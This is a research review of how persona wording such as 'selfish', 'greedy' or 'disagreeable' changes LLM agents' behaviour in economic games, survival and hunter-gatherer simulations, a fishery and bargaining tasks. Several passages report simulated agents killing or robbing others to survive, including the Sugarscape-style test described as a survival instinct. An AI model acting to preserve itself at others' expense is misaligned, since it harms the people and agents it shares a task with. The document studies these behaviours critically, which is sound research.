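Far-sightedness can't be the main reason for the selfish agents' choices, even though ten rounds of mutual silence are better for each of them than ten rounds of mutual betrayal. Half of their partners were cooperative agents, who chose B at most about 14% of the time in those games. A far-sighted selfish agent would soon stop choosing B against such a partner, since it then gets 10 in a round instead of 6. But Qwen3's selfish agents chose B 79.8% of the time on average. Even if they always chose B when they met each other, they must have chosen it about 60% of the time against cooperative agents to reach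 that average.

Another possible explanation is that the models misread the penalties as gains, which would swap the roles of the two moves. B would then be the selfish move, because it earns more whatever the partner does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). A would be the cooperative move, because each player gets 6 if both choose A but only 2 if both choose B. A model that made this mistake would appear to do the opposite of both labels while actually following them. The mistake would also explain why selfish agents kept choosing B against partners who chose A.

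The models may have misread the prompt, since its Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues deliberately kept this inconsistency from an earlier study. It can't fully explain the result, because the published rates by language imply that Qwen3's behaviour was also inverted in English, French and Vietnamese taken together, with selfish agents cooperating at least about 74% of the time and cooperative agents at most 12%. But the models had little opportunity to catch a misreading in any language, because they produced about two tokens (words or parts of words) per decision on average, barely enough to name an option. The agents in the orchard, by contrast, wrote out plans and considered consequences before they acted. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the intended game, and they note that this doesn't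 test whether the models understood it.

If the word "cooperative" causes the inversion, changing the label to "You are cooperative towards your partner" should remove it, and so should replacing the interrogation with a neutral story. If the models instead misread the penalties, neither change should help much, but writing the payoffs as gains should. Phelps and Russell used a neutral story about two partners choosing investment projects, with payoffs in dollars earned, and their cooperative agents cooperated more than their selfish ones. This result fits both explanations, and it comes from a different model, GPT-3.5.

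### The same label with smaller numbers

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both followed the labels when the penalties were 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, but did the reverse when the penalties were 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The story, the labels and the best moves were the same in both cases, so an ambiguous story can't by itself explain the reversal.

Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the effects of scale in general. Payoffs below 1 are rare in text and are split into tokens differently, so models may represent them less reliably. The story and the label stay the same as the penalties shrink, so they may have more influence when little is at stake. The effects may also come from each company's training, or from models reproducing a distorted version of how people react to high and low stakes. The experiment can't separate these causes.

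The number of decimal places in the penalties probably isn't what matters, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In a small extra test, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed the model's cooperation rate by about one percentage point or less.

Small numbers may make models more likely to misread penalties as gains, which would explain the inversion at the two smallest scales. This is speculative, but researchers could check it by asking each model, before it plays, which of the four outcomes it would like best.

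A bare label didn't have a fixed effect even within one model. The label "selfish" reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by about 18 percentage points when penalties went up to 10, but raised it by about 23 points when they went up to 1.

### A trait on top of an objective

In both prisoner's dilemma studies, every agent had a stated objective as well as a character. Phelps and Russell told all their agents, including the selfless philanthropist, to earn as much money as possible. They accepted this contradiction so that only the character description would differ between groups.

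The control group therefore gives a rough idea of how agents behave when they have a self-interested objective but no selfish character. In the dictator game, agents are told that the object is to earn money for themselves. Taken literally, that means giving nothing, but the control agents gave away 18% on average. Adding a selfish description reduced this to 5%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation from 56% to 41%.

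An instruction to earn money therefore pushed GPT-3.5 towards selfishness less than a description of a selfish person did. A plausible reason is that the model treated the objective as part of the rules, which any player would hear, and the description as a guide to how it should behave. However, the control group isn't entirely neutral, because one of its three descriptions, "You are a helpful assistant", may have encouraged some generosity.

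Han and colleagues made every agent either cooperative or selfish, with no group given the objective alone. Their results therefore show the gap between the two labels but not which label caused it. Qwen3 might choose Option B most of the time by default and switch to A only when told to be cooperative, or it might normally choose A and switch to B when told to be selfish. Running the same games without the persona line would distinguish these cases, and it would be cheap, since the full set of 2,000 games cost $13 for Qwen3.

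## When do selfish or greedy instructions lead agents to attack or rob each other?

In the economic games, a selfish player could keep all the money or betray a partner but couldn't attack anyone. Many simulated worlds allow attacks, but an agent that cares only about its own reward has reason to attack only when it would gain more than it would lose.

A selfish agent's aggression is instructed if its prompt includes an instruction to harm others, and inferred if the model, without such an instruction, treats harm as suited to the agent's character or situation. Many prompts fall between these cases because they permit harm but don't require it.

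### Attacks by agents with no assigned character

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed LLM agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. The agents use energy with every step, find more on the grid, and die when they run out. They can also reproduce, share energy with others, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

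The prompt gives agents no personality and no goal, not even survival. It presents killing as an option without recommending it, stating that agents can "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy and including a line for naming a target on every turn.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and no more is available. Staying still uses one unit per step, so each agent can survive at most about 20 steps on its own supply. Killing the other immediately would roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with the standard prompt, then again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy.

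| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, game sentence added | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, game sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
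| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Three of the eight models attacked under the standard prompt, which didn't tell them to be selfish. Some of their agents apologised first. One wrote to its target that it needed energy to survive and was "initiating attack". This fits the orchard experiment, where agents given no personality attacked about as often as those simply told to be selfish. Some models evidently attack without being told to be selfish, so an experiment on selfishness has to measure how often they do so before attributing any attacks to the trait.

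Scarcity seems to matter too. In a larger world with up to 60 agents and energy that regrows, GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked only occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini agents focused on reproducing. But this world differed from the two-agent test in both the number of agents and the amount of energy, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed something like a survival instinct from human writing, but another of their tests makes a single instinct look unlikely. They told agents to fetch a treasure and, in one version, put deadly poison in the way. If agents attacked because they were unwilling to die, the models that attacked most should also have been the most reluctant to cross the poison.

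GPT-4o fits this prediction, since it complied in only a third of the poison trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not, since it always complied but attacked in half of the starvation trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku complied as rarely as GPT-4o but never attacked, so a model that avoids dying is apparently not always willing to kill.

The researchers also suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

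### One sentence about a game

Adding the game sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, even though the sentence mentions neither selfishness nor harm and the available actions and their payoffs stayed the same. In the orchard, adding a definition of selfishness also reduced attacks. The content of the definition may explain that reduction, but an extra sentence can also change how a model interprets its whole situation.

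Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since the model attacked less once the situation was only a game. Another explanation is that the model continues the kind of text it is given, and a game between two players needn't end in violence as a story about two starving creatures often does. Both explanations predict fewer attacks, so we can't tell from this result which is right.

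The researchers also seem to have run only six trials per model and prompt, since every rate in the table is a multiple of one-sixth. GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, three attacks against none, is weaker still. At one point the researchers reverse that model's two rates, although elsewhere they give the 50% rate for the standard prompt.

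The exact word for killing seems to have mattered less. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and they report comparable behaviour without giving figures.

### Four moral types in a prehistoric world

*Why Are We Moral?* gives its agents much more detailed characters. Their four moral types come from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of concern, which starts with the self and grows to include family, a wider group and finally everyone. Eight agents, two of each type, live as hunter-gatherers for up to 80 steps, and children inherit their parent's type. The main experiments use GPT-5-mini.

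| Type | Whom the agent cares about | What its description includes about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone, including those who have hurt it | A ban on robbing and fighting, even in retaliation |
| Reciprocal | Its family, and others who would care about it in return | No mention of robbing or fighting |
| Kin-focused | Its relatives | Permission to rob, attack or kill outsiders if this helps the family |
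| Reproductive selfish | Only itself | Willingness to lie, steal, manipulate "or fight if necessary" |

The researchers had trouble defining selfishness. A purely selfish agent has no interest in having children, so its type would die out after one generation, but an agent that cares for its children is hard to tell apart from a kin-focused one. They settled on an agent that wants as many children as possible but won't raise or help them. The prompt isn't entirely consistent, because it also describes the agent as willing to fight for resources for itself and its offspring.

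The selfish agents' prompt explicitly allows them to fight, and this permission is separate from their selfish motive. The kin-focused description permits harm even more plainly, although it describes an agent that cares about more agents than the selfish one does.

All four types of agent also receive some shared instructions, which present violence as an option. They are told that success is measured by the size of their family at the end of the simulation. They are also told to keep a structured memory, with entries for planning retaliation against anyone who kills prey and doesn't share it. The possible plans include robbing the offender or fighting them to the death.

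Fighting isn't an attractive way to make a living in this world. It costs the attacker one health point and brings no food. The chance that an attack succeeds is

P = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × tanh(Δ/5),

limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, where Δ is the attacker's physical ability minus the target's. All agents in the basic setup have an ability of 6, so Δ is 0 and an attack succeeds 60% of the time. A successful one removes 6 health points. Agents start with 20, so killing a healthy one takes four hits, or nearly seven attempts on average.

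Under the rules in the prompt, a robber loses 1 point on every attempt and takes 3 if it succeeds, for an average gain of only 0.8 points. Gathering three plants brings 9 points with no loss or risk. A selfish agent that wants food should therefore gather plants when it can, and it has reason to fight only if it expects to benefit from a rival's death.

### Agents 7 and 8

In one reported case, a selfish agent did draw that conclusion. This happened in a version of the world with less food, where all agents could see each other's types. Agents 7 and 8 were the two selfish agents.

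- Step 1: Agent 4, a reciprocal agent, announces that agents 7 and 8 are selfish and a threat. It proposes that the others build up their health and then eliminate them.
- Step 2: Agent 7 attacks agent 8 without provocation, and agent 8's health falls from 20 to 14. In its reasoning, agent 7 describes agent 8 as a competitor for reproduction and writes "same type, most dangerous".
- Steps 4 to 9: Agent 7 keeps attacking. Agent 8 never hits back and spends its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with the other agents, who ignore it.
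- Step 10: Agent 5, a kin-focused agent, joins the fight and kills the weakened agent 8.
- Step 15: Agents 4 and 5 together kill agent 7. Neither selfish agent has had a child.

The researchers call agent 7's view of its own type "entirely emergent", meaning that the model came up with it while reasoning. This is fair for the choice of target, since nothing in the prompt told selfish agents to attack each other. But the prompt supplied much of what the model needed to make that choice by permitting fighting, revealing who else was selfish, and telling agents that others reliably act according to their type. Agent 7 also had the description of the selfish type in its own prompt, so it could easily conclude that agent 8 was dangerous.

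Even so, the attack seems to have served agent 7's interests poorly. Agent 7 lost health, gained no food, and weakened the only other agent with as much reason to fear the planned coalition. The published account doesn't make clear whether agent 7 had received agent 4's announcement. If it had, a more calculating agent would probably have proposed an alliance instead.

Agent 8 had the same character description as agent 7 but behaved in almost the opposite way. The same definition of selfishness produced one agent that attacked unprovoked and another that sought cooperation even while under attack. The definition's effect is therefore hard to judge from one run, because each agent on its own would have led to a different conclusion.

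The clearest example of inferred aggression in this case comes from agent 4, which proposed killing two agents even though its description emphasises fairness and trust and doesn't mention fighting. The shared instructions about retaliation may have encouraged the proposal, but the two agents hadn't yet done anything to retaliate against. Evidently, a model can also infer violent behaviour from a fairly benevolent character if that character has a group to protect.

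It is unclear why three of the founding agents are still fighting at step 15, since the researchers explain elsewhere that these agents die of old age within about ten steps.

### Twenty runs

The researchers say attacks among selfish agents have a "self-purging" effect that helps explain why selfishness fails. But they also describe such killings as rare, and they report them for the version with scarce food, which they ran only four times. Selfish agents survived to the end in one of those runs, so they don't always wipe each other out.

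The paper's main results come from 20 runs in four settings. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic setup | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Less food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
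| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs, while universal agents survived in 12. This supports the claim that selfishness does badly in this world, but it doesn't show how often selfish agents attacked. They could also have died out because others refused to hunt with them, or because their children started life with very little health and no help.

Robbery gives better evidence about the wording. Only selfish agents robbed anyone in the test cases. Kin-focused agents were explicitly allowed to rob outsiders but didn't. Permission alone therefore wasn't enough to produce robbery. Something else in the selfish description probably contributed, perhaps its complete lack of concern for others.

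When the agents' types were hidden, the selfish lineages lasted about 30 steps longer. Agents then had to judge each other by their behaviour, which took more time. Hiding the types also removed the information that agent 7 had used to single out agent 8.

To check whether their results depended on the exact wording of the prompts, the researchers asked another model, GPT-5, to guess each agent's type from its behaviour. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.89 with the original prompts, 0.87 after they changed the vocabulary and 0.86 after they changed the structure, so the types remained about equally recognisable. But an agent can be recognisably selfish because it hoards food or because it attacks people, so this test could miss a change from one to the other.

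### Greed without an attack action

In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' shared fishery, an agent can take all the fish but can't attack or rob another agent, so even a very hostile agent can show its hostility only in what it says and how it fishes.

Besides its target of 200 units, the greedy persona includes instructions to "Be Openly Selfish", to "Ignore Sustainability" and to deplete the area as quickly as possible. The last instruction goes beyond selfishness, because an agent doesn't benefit from running out of fish sooner.

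The goals even conflict with each other. To catch 200 units in twelve turns, an agent needs about 17 per turn and a fishery that lasts. Under the sample plan, the greedy agent takes 25 per turn, exhausts the fishery in turn 7 and ends up with 145. That is still more than the 120 each agent earned when all four cooperated for twelve turns, so the greedy agent gains at the others' expense.

The study uses a separate persona for threats. A threatening agent also takes 25 units, but announces that it will take everything if anyone objects. Separating greed from intimidation is useful because a model could interpret the word "selfish" as either or both. Of the six kinds of uncooperative agent in the study, the greedy ones and those that tried to grab resources first caused the fastest collapses. Threatening agents were less destructive, so it seems that an agent in a shared fishery can do more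 damage by overfishing than by intimidating others.

The researchers also tested how much the planning behind these personas contributes. They used a measure called system health, which combines how long the resource lasts, how often it survives to the end, how much agents gain, how equally they share, and how rarely they take too much. The published version, Kulshreshtha and colleagues' 2026 conference paper, gives these values for GPT-4.1 mini:

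| How the uncooperative agent got its plan | System health |
|---|---|
| No uncooperative agent | 100% |
| A model writes one plan | 51.1% |
| A model writes several plans, and the best-scoring one is used | 27.0% |
| The same, with a check that the plans follow the rules | 23.0% |
| Best-scoring plan, revised after every turn, without the rule check | 18.7% |
| Best-scoring plan, with both the check and the revisions | 16.1% |

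Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that structured planning does much more damage than a simple baseline. But even their simplest uncooperative agent follows a full turn-by-turn plan, so the comparison can't show what a bare instruction to be greedy would do, or how much a definition would add to its effect.

Choosing among several plans also produced the biggest improvement after the first plan. Part of a plan's score is how much the agent stands to gain, so this step probably selected greedier plans.

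### Robbery in a farming society

An earlier study, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), did allow direct theft. Each day, nine GPT-3.5 agents chose whether to farm, trade, rob or donate. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a violent "state of nature" by submitting to a ruler.

The agents' prompts describe self-interest in general terms, including a wish for both status and peace. They also give numerical scores for traits such as aggressiveness, or the tendency towards violence, and covetousness, or the desire for more than one needs. Separate scores let researchers raise an agent's greed without also making it more violent.

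Agents robbed each other a lot at first, although farming would usually have fed them. Dai and colleagues describe the starting conditions as scarce, but each agent began with ten units of land, and farming yields a random amount between zero and one unit of food per unit of land. An agent that farmed therefore got five units on average and needed only one per day, so it would have fallen short on about one day in ten. The early robberies are easier to attribute to the aggressive and covetous traits, the wish for status, or the model's failure to work out how much food farming would produce than to a need for food.

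A victim could resist or concede. If it conceded, it accepted the robber as its superior and expected protection in return. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, and the researchers report that relations then became more peaceful.

The rules made that ending likely once agents began to concede. Concessions were permanent, and an agent that conceded brought all its subordinates with it, so groups could merge but never split. Subordinates also couldn't resist robbery by a superior. The decline in conflict reflects these rules as well as the agents' characters, so it doesn't show that selfish agents naturally settle down. No agent in any trial donated anything, which is at least consistent with the self-interest in their prompts.

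### Instructed, permitted or inferred?

In these four studies, the agents that could attack had either no trait or a longer description that brought in violence, sabotage or status. None had only the label "selfish", so the studies can't show whether models take the word alone to imply aggression. They do show that several other parts of a prompt can introduce aggression, including the list of actions, the rules for success and the form an agent fills in to record its memories.

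| Study | Character in the prompt | Mention of harm | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | None | Killing for energy listed as an available action | Three of eight models attacked when starving, and others shared or did neither |
| *Why Are We Moral?* | Selfish agents want only to survive and have many children | Fighting permitted "if necessary", with retaliation mentioned to all agents | Only selfish agents robbed. In one case, a selfish agent attacked another, which didn't fight back |
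| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Greedy agents take as much as possible and ignore sustainability | Depletion of the shared resource set as a goal, with no attack action | Greedy agents overfished and quickly caused a collapse |
| Dai and colleagues | Self-interest, with scores for aggressiveness and covetousness | A tendency towards violence included in the scores, and robbery listed as an action | Agents robbed each other at first, then submitted to a single ruler |

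## Is it the trait or the hostile tone of the words that changes behaviour?

The word "selfish" both describes a trait and expresses disapproval of it. A model that acts differently after reading it may be responding to the idea of self-interest, to the disapproval, or to both. Many prompts, including the one in Calzolari and colleagues' fire simulation, add other harsh words that convey disapproval or hostility beyond the trait the researchers want to study.

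Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested the effect of tone by giving the same models a harsh and a neutral description of a disagreeable character, then comparing how teams of agents talked and what they achieved.

### Two ways to describe a disagreeable agent

The harsh description is a list of adjectives that psychologists use as markers of low agreeableness. It includes "very selfish", but also "very cold" and "very harsh". The neutral paraphrase is a single sentence: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy."

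The agents worked on three kinds of task:

- Coding: a team writes a program, such as a multiplayer treasure hunt. One agent writes a first version, another revises it, and a third optimises it.
- Research: a team reads the introduction to a research topic and develops a new idea from it.
- Bargaining: a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a product, such as a remote control for an air conditioner.

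The main measure for coding and research is the number of milestones a team reaches, and for bargaining it is the percentage of negotiations that end in a deal. The models were GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2024 or 2025. In the main experiments, every agent in a team had the same personality.

The error margins for bargaining imply about 100 negotiations per model and prompt, but the coding and research results seem to rest on far fewer runs. Under the neutral prompt, every average is a multiple of 0.1, which would fit ten runs per model and task. Small differences in milestones therefore don't mean much.

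### Measuring how a team talks

Keluskar and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label each piece of every message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgement. A piece can have more than one label. They then calculated the share of these acts that open up a discussion instead of closing it:

φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

Here Q, D, S and A are the numbers of questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements. If a team produces 4 questions, 2 disagreements, 6 suggestions and 8 acknowledgements, φ is 12/20, or 0.6. If the agents stopped acknowledging each other's work and changed nothing else, φ would rise to 1.

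A team of polite agents who ask many questions would also have a high φ, so a high φ doesn't necessarily mean the agents are hostile. A second measure, δ, is the number of disagreements divided by the total number of questions, disagreements and suggestions. In the example, δ is 2/12, or about 0.17.

The table shows φ in the coding task.

| Model | No personality | Loaded wording | Neutral paraphrase |
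|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Claude Sonnet 4 also reached 0.93 with the loaded wording, up from 0.77, but the neutral comparison of φ covers only the other three models. φ is almost the same for all the models with the loaded wording, but ranges from 0.44 to 0.89 across those three with the neutral paraphrase. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that studies using harsh adjectives may partly measure how models react to harsh language, and that such studies make the models look more alike than they are.

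The hostile tone seems to be what changes behaviour in GPT-4o and Grok-3. The neutral paraphrase removed about 85% of GPT-4o's rise in φ and practically all of Grok-3's, but DeepSeek kept more than three-quarters of its rise. Disagreement (δ) fell from around 0.5 under the loaded wording to zero under the neutral one for GPT-4o and Grok-3, but hardly changed for DeepSeek, going from about 0.11 to 0.13.

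That zero is a little suspicious, because agents that are "skeptical of consensus" should disagree with each other occasionally, and these never did. The neutral paraphrase may have removed the hostility and kept the trait, as the researchers intended, or it may have been too weak to produce much of the trait.

In two other tests, they gave coding teams adjectives for low conscientiousness or low openness. Words for low conscientiousness, such as "irresponsible" and "lazy", are disapproving too, yet φ stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 for GPT-4o and Grok-3 in both tests. DeepSeek's φ rose to about 0.8, and Claude's fell slightly. An unflattering description is evidently not enough to make every model talk the same way. The words apparently have to be about how the agent treats others, as "selfish" and "harsh" both are.

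### Fewer deals and fewer research milestones

The loaded wording also had large effects on what teams did, which matters more than how they talked, but the neutral paraphrase removed less of these effects than of the effects on talk. Grok-3 has no bargaining figures in the next table because it made no deals even when it was given no personality.

| Model | Deals: no personality | Deals: loaded | Deals: neutral | Research milestones: no personality | Research milestones: loaded | Research milestones: neutral |
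|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | – | – | – | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

In bargaining, the neutral paraphrase alone produced well over half of the fall in deals for all three models. The harsh words then took the deal rate almost to zero. Their effect might have been larger if the rate had had more room to fall, so these figures can't give an exact split between tone and trait. Still, an agent clearly becomes a much more difficult negotiating partner even when it reads nothing more hostile than "efficiency over diplomacy".

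The answer differed between the models tested. GPT-4o recovered most of its lost milestones when the wording was neutral instead of hostile. Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered very little. Grok-3 lost 5.2 milestones with the hostile wording and 4.6 with the neutral wording, while DeepSeek lost 3.9 and 3.7. Claude lost none with either wording.

Coding results changed less. With the loaded wording, only Grok-3 had a statistically significant drop, from about 14 milestones to 11. Keluskar and colleagues think this is because a program has to satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the team discusses it, whereas the quality of a research idea depends on the discussion.

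Harsh adjectives in the prompt can evidently harm agents' work without making their messages hostile. In the coding task, Claude's share of hostile segments rose from 12% to 43% with the loaded wording, and one of its agents called a teammate an "incompetent fool". GPT-4o wrote no hostile segments and was only curt when it disagreed. But GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its research milestones, while Claude lost none despite its hostile messages.

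### Refusing to close a deal

The disagreeable agents had agreement rates of 0% or 1%, so they might have read the list of adjectives as an order to refuse everything instead of negotiating. To check this, Keluskar and colleagues added a never-accept control, in which agents were told to keep making proposals but never finalise a deal. They then compared how often agents moved away from their opening offers.

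| Model | No personality | Loaded wording | Never-accept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 36% | 0% |

GPT-4o's disagreeable agents kept adjusting their offers almost as often as ordinary ones, then declined to sign. DeepSeek's also declined to sign, but they became stubborn about the price too. Neither pattern matched that of agents simply ordered to refuse, so the adjectives do more than stop agents from accepting offers. They also affect the two models differently, which a comparison of agreement rates would not have shown.

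The control can't separate the effect of the trait from that of the tone, because it has no counterpart with neutral wording. But self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain the agents' behaviour. A selfish seller wants a high price, but should still accept an offer that beats having no deal. Ordinary GPT-4o agents reached a deal in more than a third of their negotiations, so agents that reach one in only one out of a hundred are probably being obstinate rather than selfish. The offers were presumably worse too, since both sides were disagreeable, but two agents calculating their own gain should still reach a deal now and then.

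Disagreeable agents don't always bargain so badly. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, simulated a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a sports jersey, using GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In all three models, less agreeable agents got better results for themselves. Their prompts also used adjectives, but each agent had 15, three for each of the big five dimensions, so at most three described disagreeableness. An agent given a few disagreeable adjectives among others may bargain hard but still settle, while one given a whole list of harsh words won't settle.

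Kwon and colleagues also compared the agents with people. Across 248 human dialogues about the same dispute, no personality trait predicted how well someone did. Agreeableness may have mattered so much more in the models for reasons other than the adjectives. Unlike the agents, the people weren't told to act out their personalities. The researchers also made the value of an apology depend on an agent's agreeableness and included that value in the final score, so some of the link between agreeableness and the score may come from the design.

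### What the neutral paraphrase left out

Keluskar and colleagues say their two prompts aim at the same behaviour, but the paraphrase drops "selfish" and "uncooperative" along with the hostility, and doesn't specify whose interests the agent should serve. A person can be direct, candid and sceptical of consensus and also very generous.

GPT-4o's rise from 3.5 to 8.9 research milestones has two possible explanations. The model may have been reacting to the harshness of words such as "cold", or it may have worked badly in a team because the prompt told it to be selfish and uncooperative, and improved once the prompt no longer did. The researchers' conclusion that loaded adjectives amplify the effect depends on the first explanation, but their comparison doesn't rule out the second.

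The same problem applies to the remaining effect. Grok-3 and DeepSeek still did badly in research with the neutral paraphrase, which the researchers attribute to the trait itself. But the paraphrase describes bluntness and independence, so the result gives little information about selfishness.

Other researchers have made a similar substitution. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting users' messages in a disagreeable style, described as "skeptical, direct, and resistant to social pressure". This description also leaves out selfishness. The omission makes sense for messages, where style matters most, but it suggests that when researchers remove the hostility from disagreeableness, they tend to keep the bluntness and lose the greed.

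A closer test would keep the self-interest and change only the tone, for example by comparing "you are selfish" with "you give priority to your own interests". People have rated 500 English adjectives for social desirability on a scale from −3 to +3. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a random sample of 100 of these adjectives ratings very similar to people's. Researchers could therefore use such ratings to measure how much disapproval a word carries, for these models as well as for people, before putting it into a prompt.

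Prompts can also describe self-interest without trait adjectives. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave eight models profiles of human participants based on how much weight each person gave to their own outcomes relative to those of others. The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either stop and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. Models with more prosocial profiles were less likely to stop, as people with such profiles are. The degree of self-interest can therefore change a model's choices without words like "cold" or "harsh". However, the study didn't compare these profiles with loaded adjectives, so it doesn't show how much the adjectives would add.

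An antisocial trait does not have to make a model sound hostile. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) assigned GPT-4o mini a personality low in honesty-humility, a dimension whose low end includes insincerity and greed. The model responded with excessive flattery, and its text became less toxic. An experimenter who checked only for hostile language would have missed the antisocial trait.

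### Does training make antisocial words act strangely?

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the large effects of low agreeableness to the way companies train their models to be helpful and cooperative. In their view, a prompt for high agreeableness changes little because the model is already about as agreeable as it can be, while a prompt for low agreeableness conflicts with its training. They also suggest that harsh adjectives trigger responses related to safety training, which could be why such different models talk alike.

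The first half of this doesn't fit their own bargaining results. A prompt for high agreeableness raised GPT-4o's rate of deals from 37% to 71% and Claude's from 31% to 60%, so both models had plenty of room to cooperate more.

Other researchers use the same training to explain the opposite result, that models are not antisocial enough:

- In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents with greedy beliefs played ultimatum games. Their results fell short of what greed would predict, and the study suggests cooperative training as the reason.
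- *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) found that some models' texts leaned strongly towards particular levels of agreeableness even when the prompt asked for the opposite. It suggests that their usual role as an assistant gets in the way.
- *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulations, concludes that safety-tuned agents often suppress realistic conflict.

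An explanation for why models sometimes show too much hostility and sometimes too little has to predict when each will happen. Training may mainly make models worse at subtler bad behaviour, such as manipulation, which would leave overt insults and threats as the easiest way to play a nasty character. A model told to be selfish might then attack others because it is bad at anything more cunning.

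### Villains who shout

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this idea. Models played 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the story.

Another model then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

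S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has one lapse of severity 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
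| Villains, who actively seek to harm others | 2.62 |

Scores drop most between flawed but good characters and egoists, and hardly change between egoists and villains. This suggests that models already have trouble with ordinary self-interest, even without malice. Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help, and it slightly lowered their scores for egoists and villains.

Yi and colleagues report that models often replace manipulation with crude aggression, but they base this on a qualitative reading, not a count. Their printed example is a scene between two scheming fantasy rulers. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, had them shout insults and make physical threats, and lost 16 points for lapses in character. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations and lost 8. The example shows that the substitution can happen, but showing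 that it is typical would take a count across many scenes.

The link to safety training is even weaker. Yi and colleagues point out that selfish characters get high penalties, at 3.44 among egoists and 3.52 among villains. But loyal characters get higher ones, at 3.59 and 3.74, and even loyal moral paragons get 3.43. There is no obvious reason why safety training would make loyalty harder to portray. There are only 23 loyal characters at each of the egoist and villain levels, but the comparison suggests that some traits are hard to act, or that the rating model scores them more strictly.

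The ranking of models doesn't settle the question either. The researchers consider the Claude models especially safety-trained and note that they play villains poorly, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse. The models also differ in many ways besides safety training, so isolating its effect would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

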